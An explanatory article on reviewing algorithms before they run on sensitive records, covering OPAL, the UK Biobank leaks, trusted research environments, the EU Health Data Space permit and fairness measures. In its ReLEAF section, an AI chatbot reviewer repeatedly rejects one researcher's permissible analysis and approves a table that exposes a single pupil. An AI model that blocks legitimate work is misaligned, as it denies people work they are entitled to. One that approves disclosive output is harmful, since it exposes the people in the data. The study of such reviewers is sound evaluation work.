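# Vetting algorithms for fairness and safety before they run on sensitive data

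## Running algorithms on data that cannot be copied

Vetting an algorithm means reviewing it before it may run on a particular set of data. The practice grew out of a change in how organisations share sensitive records. A hospital, tax office or telephone company that wanted outsiders to study its records used to send them a copy. Many now keep the records on their own machines. The outsider sends in a program, and someone has to decide whether it may run. If it is approved, the organisation runs it and sends back only the results.

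Three parties take part. The submitter is the person or organisation that wants its algorithm to run on the data. The data holder keeps the data and runs approved algorithms. The approver decides whether a given algorithm may run on a given dataset for a stated use. A hospital that reviews requests for its own records is both approver and data holder. The approver can also be an outside committee, which may have to decide without seeing any records, because an overseer who can see everything is one more party able to misuse the data. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the recursive oversight problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*.

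### Why the data stays where it is

Trask and colleagues trace much of the trouble with data sharing to copying. Whoever receives a copy controls it from then on. Contracts and laws may punish misuse afterwards, but nothing technical prevents it. Bundling, the difficulty of sharing one fact without also sharing others, makes this worse. For example, showing a driving licence at a bar proves the holder's age but also reveals everything else on the card.

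UK Biobank stores genetic and health data on some 500,000 British volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download records without names or addresses, under a contract that required them to delete the files when their project ended. In June 2026 it was still working out how to confirm that they had done so. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that such records had ended up online dozens of times, in one case including hospital diagnoses with dates for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter working with one volunteer used the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find their diagnoses.

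How much this matters is in dispute. In its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) says it knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that participant's cooperation. Rocher and Morley (2026) argue in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that records with common demographic and health details are often unique, so they can be re-identified even when the dataset is incomplete. Both claims can be true. Someone who identifies a participant out of malice has no reason to announce it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is small.

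By then UK Biobank had moved away from giving researchers copies of its data. Since mid-2024 nearly all researchers had had to work on its own cloud platform, which restricted downloads of participants' records. They could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained individual records. In April 2026 data from the platform appeared in three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. In one case a postgraduate who did not belong to the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It shut the platform until it could check whatever leaves it. Most secure environments for health data already had such a check, according to HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*. The University of Manchester's event notice *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* describes a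 staged reopening in December 2026.

Keeping the data in place is therefore only half of the protection. Trask and colleagues distinguish input privacy, which lets someone process information without seeing it, from output privacy, which prevents the recipient of a result from inferring the information used to produce it. The platform restricted copying but did not restrict what the output could reveal.

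All three listings also led back to projects that UK Biobank had approved. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude that oversight has to continue after access begins. That is right, but what the approval covered also matters. UK Biobank approved researchers and projects, and the researchers then worked directly on the records. The approval can instead cover a specific algorithm, and the data holder can refuse to run anything else.

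### The Open Algorithms design

Open Algorithms, or OPAL, takes this stricter course. It came out of research at the MIT Media Lab. *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2017) gave an early full statement of it, using principles that the two had published with two co-authors in a 2016 book chapter. The paper is about online identity, where one company today vouches for a customer to another by passing on fixed facts, such as the customer's city of residence. Hardjono and Pentland proposed that the second company should instead choose an algorithm from an approved list and receive only its answer.

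In this design, the algorithm travels to the data, and raw data never leaves its repository. The data therefore stays spread across many repositories, with no central pool to attract thieves. A repository may return only "safe answers", which do not reveal anyone's identity without that person's consent. In practice, these may be limited to totals and averages. The people whose data is used must agree to the algorithm being run, so someone has to explain it to them in terms they understand, and they can withdraw their agreement later. Data holders may also form a "trust network", in which they follow common legal rules and vet algorithms together.

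The most important principle here is Hardjono and Pentland's requirement that algorithms be "safe" from bias, discrimination, privacy violations and other unintended consequences. They make the data owner responsible for analyzing an algorithm thoroughly before publishing it for use. This requirement is much broader than the one for safe answers, which concerns only privacy. From here on, "safety" has the broader meaning of protecting the people in the data and the people affected by the results from exposure of personal records, discrimination and foreseeable harmful use. These two groups need not be the same, since a hospital's old records may shape the treatment of patients who have never been there.

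An OPAL request runs as follows:

1. Once an algorithm has passed vetting, it goes into a template with a description, an identification number, the name of the repository it is meant for, the layout of the data it expects and, if there is a charge, the price. The data provider or the algorithm's author signs the template digitally, so that others can check where it came from.
2. The querier, meaning whoever wants an answer, picks a template and uses it to fill in an "OPAL contract", a small structured file that identifies the algorithm. The querier signs the contract and sends it to the repository, with payment if necessary.
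3. The repository checks the signature and the querier's identity and runs the algorithm on its data.
4. It puts the result into a response file, signs that too and sends it back. A log keeps every request and response for later audit.

A repository can always decline a query, for instance when it detects a string of related ones. Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018) add in *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes* that it can filter a result further before releasing it.

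The signatures establish who sent what, but not whether the algorithm deserved its approval. In their 2017 paper, Hardjono and Pentland call fairness "crucial" when vetting a new algorithm for a given dataset and use, but only in a closing discussion of future directions, and they name no measure, threshold or test for it. They also leave the word "algorithm" undefined on purpose, so that each deployment can define it. The drawback is that a check that suits a simple count may be useless for a program that learns from data.

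Lepri and colleagues, among them Pentland, want experts, policy makers and citizens to examine the algorithms, and they would let experts, public institutions or representatives of the affected communities sign the templates. They concede that vetting cannot guarantee the quality of the output, which depends on the quality of the input data, and that OPAL does not by itself control for bias in that data. If past decisions were discriminatory and the records reflect them, an approver who reads only the algorithm will find nothing wrong. OPAL has built-in privacy protections (aggregate answers, filters, refusals) but relies on the reviewers' judgment for fairness.

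### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

OPAL's first trials used call detail records, the logs that telephone companies keep for billing. Analysts can use these records to estimate where people live and how they move. *OPAL's vision to leverage data for societal development* (Pentland and Letouzé, 2017) announced pilots with the operators Sonatel in Senegal and Telefónica in Colombia and with both countries' national statistical offices, funded with 1.5 million euros from the French development agency. Users would request preset indicators, such as population density, and the operators would compute them behind their firewalls.

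Much of the early work was consultation. Ricard's *Open Algorithms* describes workshops in Dakar and Bogotá and a survey of needs that produced 46 ideas for uses in Senegal and 40 in Colombia. Participants in both countries worried that someone might re-identify individuals, and they cared more about who would govern the system than about its technology. Each country was to have a local ethics committee. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*, the operators had built demonstration versions with three algorithms by late 2018. By then, two years of call records were available in Senegal and three in Colombia, and the platform worked end to end on real Senegalese data while security tests continued. In early 2020, OPAL's founders asked Flowminder, an organisation that works with mobile phone data, to take the idea further among mobile operators,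 and Flowminder began with Digicel in Haiti.

The pilots showed that a telephone company, a statistical office and a data protection authority can agree on such an arrangement. They are little help on fairness, because the milestones in the case study include contracts, ethics committees and security tests but no test for discrimination. The plans of one Colombian user, the peace research group Fundación Ideas para la Paz, show why that could matter. The group wanted to estimate displacement caused by the conflict, and also to learn where small-scale drug dealing would move after a police operation and which areas might become distribution centres. A map of those areas can bring heavier policing to everyone who lives in them, including people who never owned a phone, even if it contains only totals and exposes nobody's calls. An approver who knows the algorithm and the dataset but not the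 intended use would miss this risk.

### Fixed rules and training procedures

*OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses population density as a worked example in describing the platform. In its simplest form, a population density algorithm counts the phones in each district in each hour. This is a fixed rule, meaning its behaviour is settled before it runs on the data, and a reviewer can learn from the code what it will do with any record. A model already trained elsewhere is also a fixed rule, although it may be far harder to read.

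Suppose a submitter sends a hospital a training procedure, a program that uses past admissions to build a model for predicting which patients will return within a month. The model that will eventually be used to assess patients does not exist when the hospital approves the program. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes a "trainer" from the "screener" it produces, and warns that people tend to overlook the difference. It also explains that the screener cannot do "literally anything", because it follows mechanically from the choices people made in constructing the trainer. A reviewer can examine those choices: which outcome to predict, which columns to use, and which records to learn from.

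Vetting an algorithm provides limited assurance when the approver cannot see the data. The same training code will produce different models at a city hospital and a rural one, and the approver cannot tell from the code alone which model will treat patients worse. Hardjono and Pentland foresaw training under OPAL, with each data server fitting a model to its own records and sending the model to the querier. A new algorithm then leaves the repository, and the querier can apply it to other people. The meaning of a "safe answer" is much less clear for a model than for a count.

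### Three questions about one property

An approver who asks whether an algorithm is fair, or private, may be asking any of three things, and a few terms are needed to distinguish them. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on the basis of which discrimination is unlawful or suspect. A group is everyone who shares one value of that attribute, such as all women. The population is everyone whom the results will affect, and a sample is the part of the population whose records someone has. Sonatel's call records cover a sample of the people of Senegal, which is unrepresentative because it excludes people without phones.

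A hypothetical tax office uses a fixed rule that selects a return for audit when deductions exceed 30% of income. The rule does not use the taxpayer's sex.

Some properties of an algorithm hold for every dataset. For example, a reviewer can establish from the code that a rule does not use sex, and this will be true whatever tax returns the rule is run on.

A rule's fairness gap, the difference between groups in a chosen rate, can vary from one dataset to another. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 returns from women and 1,000 from men, and the rule selects 120 of the women's and 60 of the men's. The selection rates are 12% and 6%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. In a neighbouring office with the same number of returns from each group, the rule might select 80 from each and leave no gap. Because the code is the same in both offices, measuring the gap requires access to the returns or to totals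 drawn from them.

**Will the gap be similar for the people affected later?** The rule will decide about next year's taxpayers, most of whose returns do not exist yet. If the 2,000 returns were a random sample of next year's, the gap in that population would probably be between about 3.5 and 8.5 points (a 95% confidence interval). But the interval means little if parliament changes the rules on deductions or the office takes over a new region. Any conclusion about next year's taxpayers therefore depends on an assumption about how their returns will resemble those in the file, and the file cannot prove that assumption.

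It is easy to answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another. A submitter can prove that the code never uses a protected attribute, whatever the dataset, without showing how large the gap is in this one. If a data holder measures a small gap in its own records, the gap may not be small among the people the rule will be applied to.

If the algorithm is a training procedure, nobody can measure the finished model's gap on this dataset before approving the run, whatever access they have, because the model does not exist yet. The approver can look for a property that the procedure gives to every model it produces, or allow the training on condition that someone tests the model before it leaves the data holder's machines.

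## How an algorithm is approved and what reviewers look at

Suppose the submitter of the hospital readmission model now looks for records to train it on. The required submission depends on who keeps the records. The submitter writes a project plan for a trusted research environment, or sends the program itself to a remote-execution system. From 2029, the submitter will also be able to apply to a public body for a permit under the European Health Data Space, and that application need not contain code.

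### A project plan under the Five Safes

A trusted research environment is a secure computer system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking them away. The UK's Office for National Statistics runs one, the Secure Research Service. It follows the Five Safes framework, which Tava, Alves and Green outline in *Data Fairness in Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* (2025). For the readmission model, the framework consists of five questions. Are the researchers competent and trustworthy (safe people)? Is the study a proper use of the records (safe projects)? Does the computer system prevent copying (safe settings)? Has someone removed enough identifying detail (safe data)? Could the results expose a patient (safe outputs)?

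The submitter describes the project's purpose and plan of analysis, and the research environment's staff review the application by hand, as Ito, Hsu and Ogata explain in *ReLEAF* (2026). After approval, the researchers work directly on records in which codes replace names. The staff have the data but usually have no finished program to read when they decide. Their approval limits certain people to a stated project, but the researchers can write the training code afterwards and keep changing it. The next scheduled check comes when a result is about to leave the environment. Some environments omit that check, according to Tava and colleagues.

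Getting access to data is slow. Ito and colleagues cite a study published in 2021 that found access times of 8 to 15 months at three British providers of health data. They also point out that researchers must commit to a plan before seeing the data. The plan that reviewers approve may therefore be partly guesswork.

### Code review with two servers

PySyft is open-source software from the OpenMined community for running code on data that the code's author cannot see. The data owner can approve or refuse each request by hand or set a policy that does so automatically (Hall, Jay and colleagues, *Syft 0.5*, 2021). Fields, Islam and colleagues chose review by hand in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026). The data owner, Concordia University Wisconsin, had records of 720 students from its 2021 cohort, 192 of whom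 had left. Three researchers, one each from Concordia, Marquette and Georgetown, tried to predict which students would leave.

The study used two servers. The "low-side" server was open to all the researchers and held only invented records. The "high-side" server, at Concordia, held the real records and had no direct internet connection. The data owner made the invented records by filling each column with values of the right type and range, such as a grade average between 0 and 4.0. These records had no statistical relationship to any real student, but they were good enough to test whether a program ran.

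The researchers built their models on the invented records and submitted the code. The data owner read it, and an administrator used a dedicated laptop to transfer approved code to the high-side server, where it ran on the real records. The researchers received the scores, revised their models and submitted again.

The data owner checked each submission for malicious code, compliance with the rules on output and technical validity. It could release totals and scores unchanged, but could release results with a separate line for each student only after random noise was added under differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change an output. The Georgetown researcher's analysis needed such results, so the data owner added the noise before releasing them.

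This reviewer could see the code, the real records and every output before its release, far more than most approvers can see. The approval covered one version of one program, so a revised model had to be reviewed again. Fields and colleagues don't report how long reviews took, but they name the cycles of submission and review as the drawback of working this way. To keep the code easy to review, they allowed only standard models from one software library and excluded neural networks, which carry extra privacy risks and would have needed stricter review.

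### Language models as first readers

Code review takes up an expert's time, so Ito and colleagues at Kyoto University tried having language models review the code before the expert does. Their system, ReLEAF, holds records of how schoolchildren study, and its organisation is based on PySyft's. Researchers first explore synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. If they find something, they can ask for their code to run on the real records.

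In the first of three trials, four graduate students created 38 requests over five weeks. Three language models independently judged each request against written criteria and commented on it. The student then either withdrew the request or sent it to a human reviewer, who was one of the authors and an expert in disclosure control. The students withdrew 8 requests after the models' reviews, and 4 of the other 30 ended in rejection. The approval rate did not rise over the five weeks, so there is no clear sign that the students got better at meeting the criteria. In a group discussion afterwards, several said they had simply followed the majority of the three models.

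A trial with four people is too small to show how well such a system works. If 30 requests reached the human, the rejection rate was 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 31%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the requests as independent when the same four students wrote them all. The trial also had no comparison group without model review, and nobody knows whether the human would have approved the 8 withdrawn requests. But a small trial can still reveal a problem. In this one, students let the models vote instead of thinking about the criteria, and Ito and colleagues replaced the compulsory review with an optional chatbot.

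In the second trial, six researchers made 40 requests, and the human approved 29. In the third, 90 undergraduates made 203 requests, and the human rejected 13. The chatbot repeatedly and mistakenly rejected one researcher's analysis, which the human then approved. It also mistakenly approved a table that hid the scores of small groups but still showed that exactly one pupil was in the least active group, and the human rejected the table.

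Most human reviews took less than 30 minutes in the second trial and less than 10 in the third. Reviews got faster partly because the reviewer in the third trial did not read the code closely if the output was understandable from its labels. As Ito and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that submitters are honest. A dishonest one could extract personal records by putting false labels on a table.

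### A permit under the European Health Data Space

Under the European Union's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025), each member state has one or more public authorities, called health data access bodies, that decide who may reuse health records for purposes other than treating the patient. Applicants must explain who they are, who would use the data, what they want to do with it and what benefits they expect. They must also describe the records they need, their safeguards against misuse, and the software tools and computing power they require. The application requirements do not include the algorithm's code.

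The access body does not have the records at this stage either, because it requests them from the hospital only after issuing the permit. It therefore decides from descriptions. It must check that the purpose is allowed, that the data is necessary for it, that the processing complies with data protection law, and that the applicant is qualified and has adequate safeguards. If national law requires an ethics review, the body checks that too.

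The permit specifies the data, the purpose, the people with access, the duration and any special conditions. It can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more. The permit holder works in a secure processing environment, much as in a trusted research environment, and can change its code as long as it stays within the permit. Anyone who uses the data for a prohibited purpose or tries to re-identify people risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The body can also revoke the permit and bar the holder for up to five years.

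The body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. The hospital then has three months to deliver the data, and the body can extend that deadline by three months too. Once it has the data, the body normally has two months to make it available. The whole process can therefore take 8 months without extensions, or 14 with both. For public bodies with a public health mandate, the decision is due within two months, with a possible one-month extension.

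An applicant that needs only statistics can make a "health data request" instead. The access body returns an anonymised statistical answer, and the applicant never gets access to the records. This part of the regulation is the closest to OPAL, but it is of little use to someone who wants to take away a trained model.

The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025. Its deadlines are still untested because its rules on reuse don't apply until 26 March 2029 for most data and 26 March 2031 for some kinds, including genomic data.

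### Allowed purposes and prohibited uses

Article 53 lists six purposes for which an access body may grant access. Three are reserved for public bodies and those working on their behalf: protecting public or occupational health, making policy and regulations, and producing official statistics. Anyone can apply for the other three, which are teaching in the health and care sectors, improving care, and scientific research. Under the article, scientific research can expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms.

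Article 54 prohibits certain uses whatever the stated purpose:

- taking decisions that are detrimental to people or groups and have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects
- discriminating against people on the basis of the data, for example in job offers, insurance or loans
- advertising or marketing
- developing harmful products or services, such as tobacco or weapons
- activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law

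*D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) is a non-binding guide to applying these lists, written for TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that prepares for the new rules. It advises reviewers to read the two articles together, checking that the application fits an allowed purpose and that nothing in it points to a prohibited use. The burden of proof lies with the applicant. If something is unclear, reviewers should keep asking until they have an answer rather than make assumptions.

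Training an algorithm is not an allowed purpose in itself. According to the guideline, it has to be part of genuine scientific research, and applicants cannot show this just by ticking a box. Reviewers can ask for a study protocol, ethics approval or evidence of peer review. A commercial interest does not disqualify a project, but a project that mainly gives an existing system more training and adds little knowledge is a borderline case. The readmission model would probably qualify if its developers had a sound protocol. Once hospitals were using it, the developers could apply again under "improving care" to update it with newer records. Andacheh and colleagues give a very similar example.

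Prohibited uses are harder to detect, because applicants rarely admit to them. In some countries, studies presented as research into the causes of cancer turned out to come from organisations linked to the tobacco industry. The guideline therefore tells reviewers to consider who is applying, what decisions the project could lead to and whether it could foreseeably exclude people from something. Warning signs include risk scores with consequences for individuals, automated profiling for health insurance, and AI that makes binding clinical decisions without human oversight.

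A readmission score could well count as a risk score of this kind. But in the public consultation on the draft, some respondents warned against banning tools that identify high-risk patients to give them better care. A reviewer would have to find out what the hospital intends to do with a high score, which can't be determined from the code.

### How much of the review concerns fairness

Very little of it does. The table sorts the criteria by what they protect.

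| Arrangement | Privacy and security | Purpose, people and method | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Safes | Settings, data, outputs | People, projects | No separate heading |
| Student-retention study | Malicious code, rules on output | Technical validity | None |
| ReLEAF, final criteria | Four rules on disclosure, plus bans on network access and writing files | Three rules on validity; the rest are technical | None |
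| Health data permit | Lawful processing, no more data than necessary, safeguards | Allowed purpose, qualified applicant, ethics review where required | Ban on discriminatory decisions |

Tava and colleagues similarly say that research environments concentrate on privacy, security and verifiability and often overlook equity. They want fairness to have the same standing as risk management, and suggest appointing fairness officers and giving people a way to challenge decisions. By fairness they mean how the risks and benefits of using data are shared across society, which is broader than a model's fairness gap. An environment could therefore follow all their advice without comparing a model's errors for women and men.

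In the student-retention study, the data owner could probably have run the models and made such a comparison. The invented records had columns for gender, ethnicity and religion, and the real records presumably had the same ones. Fields and colleagues report results separately for students who left and students who stayed, but not by gender or ethnicity. The models identified only 37% to 42% of the students who left. A university that used them to decide whom to help would miss most of the students at risk, and the published results don't show whether some groups would fare worse than others.

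The health data permit comes closest to a fairness check. None of the eight criteria for issuing a permit mentions discrimination, but the last requires compliance with the rest of the chapter, which includes Article 54. Two of the 12 entries in the guideline's checklist cover detrimental or discriminatory decisions, and each is a single question about whether the data could lead to them. Andacheh and colleagues give no measure or threshold to help reviewers answer.

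The article also prohibits a use of data rather than requiring a property of a model. If the readmission model misses twice as many returning patients among women as among men because the training records describe women's illnesses less well, the permit holder has still only trained a model and has made no decision about anyone. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that discrimination can also arise from a biased selection of training data. The guideline mentions bias testing as an example of legitimate AI work but does not make it a condition for a permit. According to the guideline, it is also unclear whether an access body may demand transparency about an AI system at all.

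### Whether access bodies can do the work

Quinn (2025), in *The Impossible Job of Health Data Access Bodies*, doubts that these bodies can carry out even the review that the regulation already requires. Reviewers need to understand data protection law, research ethics and the science behind each application. Key terms such as "scientific research" are so broad that reviewers have to judge case by case whether they apply. Reviewers must also check every condition, because an application has to meet them all. Quinn expects many applications, especially in large countries, and the deadlines are short. He fears that the bodies will be overburdened unless they are very well resourced, and in his subtitle he asks whether they will end up as a "rubber stamp forum". He recommends defining their tasks more pragmatically.

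The European Union gave access bodies some relief. They can charge fees that cover the cost of assessment, extend their deadline when they have many applications, and forward an application to a "trusted health data holder", an organisation with the expertise to assess requests for its own data. Andacheh and colleagues add that access bodies can consult scientific advisory boards and ethics committees, and they recommend common European standards so that each country does not have to work everything out alone. They also note that existing data platforms reduce misuse by combining safeguards such as detailed research proposals, statisticians who take part in the review, binding agreements and publication of what was approved.

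This is a reasonable answer to the lack of expertise but a weaker one to the volume of work, because advisory boards also take time and a trusted data holder may itself be short of staff. Andacheh and colleagues themselves want the European Commission to prepare for countries that cannot afford adequate access bodies. Quinn's flood of applications is still a forecast, since the rules on reuse do not apply yet. If he is right, testing a model for discrimination would add to duties that may already be too much for these bodies, so it would have to take them little work or be done by someone else.

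ReLEAF's reviews took only 10 to 30 minutes, but they covered short programs and a few familiar datasets, and they did not address legal questions or later use. The chatbot's mistakes also don't support leaving an access body's decision to a language model.

### Approval to use data and approval of a product

The bias requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to AI systems as products. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market or into service, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, accuracy, human oversight and examining the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For many kinds of system, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

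These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The readmission model might need both kinds of approval. Before the model exists, the access body would decide whether these developers may use these records for this purpose. If the finished model counted as high-risk, its provider would then have to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements before hospitals could use it. The permit would not count as evidence of that, because the access body would have issued it before anyone could test the model.

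A completed conformity assessment would not give the provider any right to run the model on a particular hospital's records, and the hospital might learn little from it about how large the fairness gap would be among its own patients. Andacheh and colleagues suggest that access bodies work with the authorities responsible for the AI Act, but mainly to identify applicants who want to build systems that the Act prohibits.

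## Fairness measures and the data each one needs

To test an algorithm against a ban on discrimination, such as the one in the European Health Data Space, an approver has to choose a rate to compare between groups and the largest gap it will accept. An algorithm can pass one test and fail another on the same records. The choice of rate also determines who can run the test, because some measures need data that an approver cannot get.

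### Measures that compare groups

Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns for audit. In a trial, the office audits all 2,000 returns, including those the model did not flag. It finds that 50% of the returns in group A and 20% of those in group B are incorrect. These percentages are the groups' base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect and flagged (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
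| Correct but flagged (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Incorrect but not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Correct and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |
| All returns (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The common group measures are ratios of these counts. An approver could require any of them to be equal or nearly equal in the two groups.

| Requirement | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
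|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share flagged (demographic parity) | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 20% | Fail |
| Equal true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Pass |
| Equal false positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% | Fail |
| Equalised odds | Equal TPR and equal FPR | 80%, 20% | 80%, 5% | Fail |
| Equal false discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 20% | Pass |
| Equal false positive share | FP / N | 10% | 4% | Fail |

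Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, does not account for whether flags are correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is selected. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model. If the tax office had to flag 350 returns in each group, at least 150 of the flags in group B would be wrong, because only 200 of that group's returns are incorrect.

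Hardt and his co-authors instead proposed equalised odds, which a perfect model always passes, and a weaker requirement, equal opportunity, which compares only the true positive rate. They had favourable decisions in mind, such as loans, where people who would repay should have the same chance of getting one across groups. An audit is a burden, so a taxpayer with a correct return cares more about the false positive rate. The true positive rate matters more for a readmission model that triggers extra care, because patients lose out when the model misses them.

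If the false discovery rate is equal, a flag is equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova calls this predictive parity and defines it using the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for a welfare model, is the number of wrongful flags divided by the size of the whole group. It shows how the burden of wrongful flags is spread, but it can be misleadingly low in a group with few correct returns. If 95% of a group's returns were incorrect, the share could never exceed 5%, even if the office audited everyone.

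Many models produce a score instead of a flag. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. For example, the same fraction of returns scored 0.7 must be incorrect in group A as in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which that fraction must also be 0.7. If "flagged" and "not flagged" count as two scores, the tax model fails even the weaker version. Flagged returns are incorrect 80% of the time in both groups, but unflagged returns are incorrect 20% of the time in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800).

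### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group averages can hide unequal treatment of two very similar people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. They assume that someone has defined a number d(x, y) for how different two people, x and y, are for the task at hand. The condition is:

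D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities of the possible results for person x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two taxpayers are 0.1 apart, their chances of an audit may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this condition. For example, the earlier rule with its 30% limit on deductions selects a taxpayer at 30.1% but not one at 29.9%, although any sensible measure would place them close together.

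The hard part of individual fairness is defining d, the measure of how different two people are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) argues that experts have to set this measure with care, and gives the example of two job applicants with a year of experience each, one with a bachelor's degree and one with a master's. How far apart the two are is a judgment about the job that no dataset supplies. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees similar results for two groups only when the chosen measure places the groups, taken as a whole, close together.

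Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether a person would have received the same prediction as a member of another group. Their condition is:

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual value of it, and a′ is any other value. X is the person's other recorded characteristics. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. The equation must hold for every possible prediction y.

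Testing for counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each characteristic depends on the others and on unrecorded background factors. Changing only the entry for race in a record is not enough, because race may have influenced other entries. The analyst infers the background factors from the person's record, changes the protected attribute, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

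Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without using race. In a simple linear model, adding race removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate aggressive driving from a preference for red cars. An approver who only checked that the code ignored race would pass the unfair model and reject the fair one.

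This result depends on the causal model being right. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that the definition refers to the true causal model, but an analyst has only a fitted approximation. Hardt and colleagues prove that it is not always possible to tell from predictions, group membership and outcomes which of two causal explanations is correct, even when the two suggest different views of what is fair.

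### Which checks need the records

| What the check needs | What it can establish | Can someone without the records do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Whether the algorithm uses a protected attribute | Yes |
| Outputs only | Overall share flagged, with no comparison of groups | From totals |
| Outputs and group | Demographic parity | From totals for each group |
| The same, plus true outcomes for flagged people | False discovery rate, false positive share | From totals for each group |
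| The same, plus true outcomes for everyone else | True and false positive rates, equalised odds, calibration | From totals for each group, and for each score in the case of calibration |
| The algorithm and a measure of similarity | Individual fairness | Yes, for a fixed rule, if the condition must hold for every possible pair of people |
| The algorithm and a causal model | Counterfactual fairness | Yes, if the model is accepted and the algorithm uses only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence; otherwise usually not |

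True outcomes are often unavailable. Outside a trial, a tax office learns the true outcome only for the returns it audits. If it audits only flagged returns, it can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not the false positive rate, because it doesn't know how many unflagged returns were correct. Demographic parity doesn't require true outcomes, which is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026).

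Recorded outcomes can also be wrong in a way that favours one group. Kusner and colleagues point out that a person without an arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often even if they commit no more crimes. A model could then satisfy equalised odds on the arrest records and still reproduce the effects of the patrols.

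An outside approver can compare flags using only the eight counts for TP, FP, FN and TN in the tax example, without seeing individual returns, although rates from small groups are uncertain. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine a fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowances. The institute had neither the input data nor access to the model, but its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

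Someone who holds the data must still produce the counts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *FAIRZK* that a model cannot be fair on every possible input unless it is trivial, such as one that always gives the same answer. Suppose a model ignores sex and flags some returns but not others. Anyone could assemble a dataset in which all the flagged returns came from women and all the others from men. An approver who has only the code therefore needs some information or assumption about the population to establish demographic parity for a useful model.

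### Why a model cannot pass every test

The tax model's mixed results follow from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The outcome is true for pN people, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrongful ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrongful flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is false gives the false positive rate:

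FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

In the tax example, PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20% without changing its TPR, the office would have to flag 160 correct returns instead of 40, and half of its flags in that group would then be wrong.

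Chouldechova derived this formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Her version writes the true positive rate as 1 minus the false negative rate. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. With equal PPV and equal TPR, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

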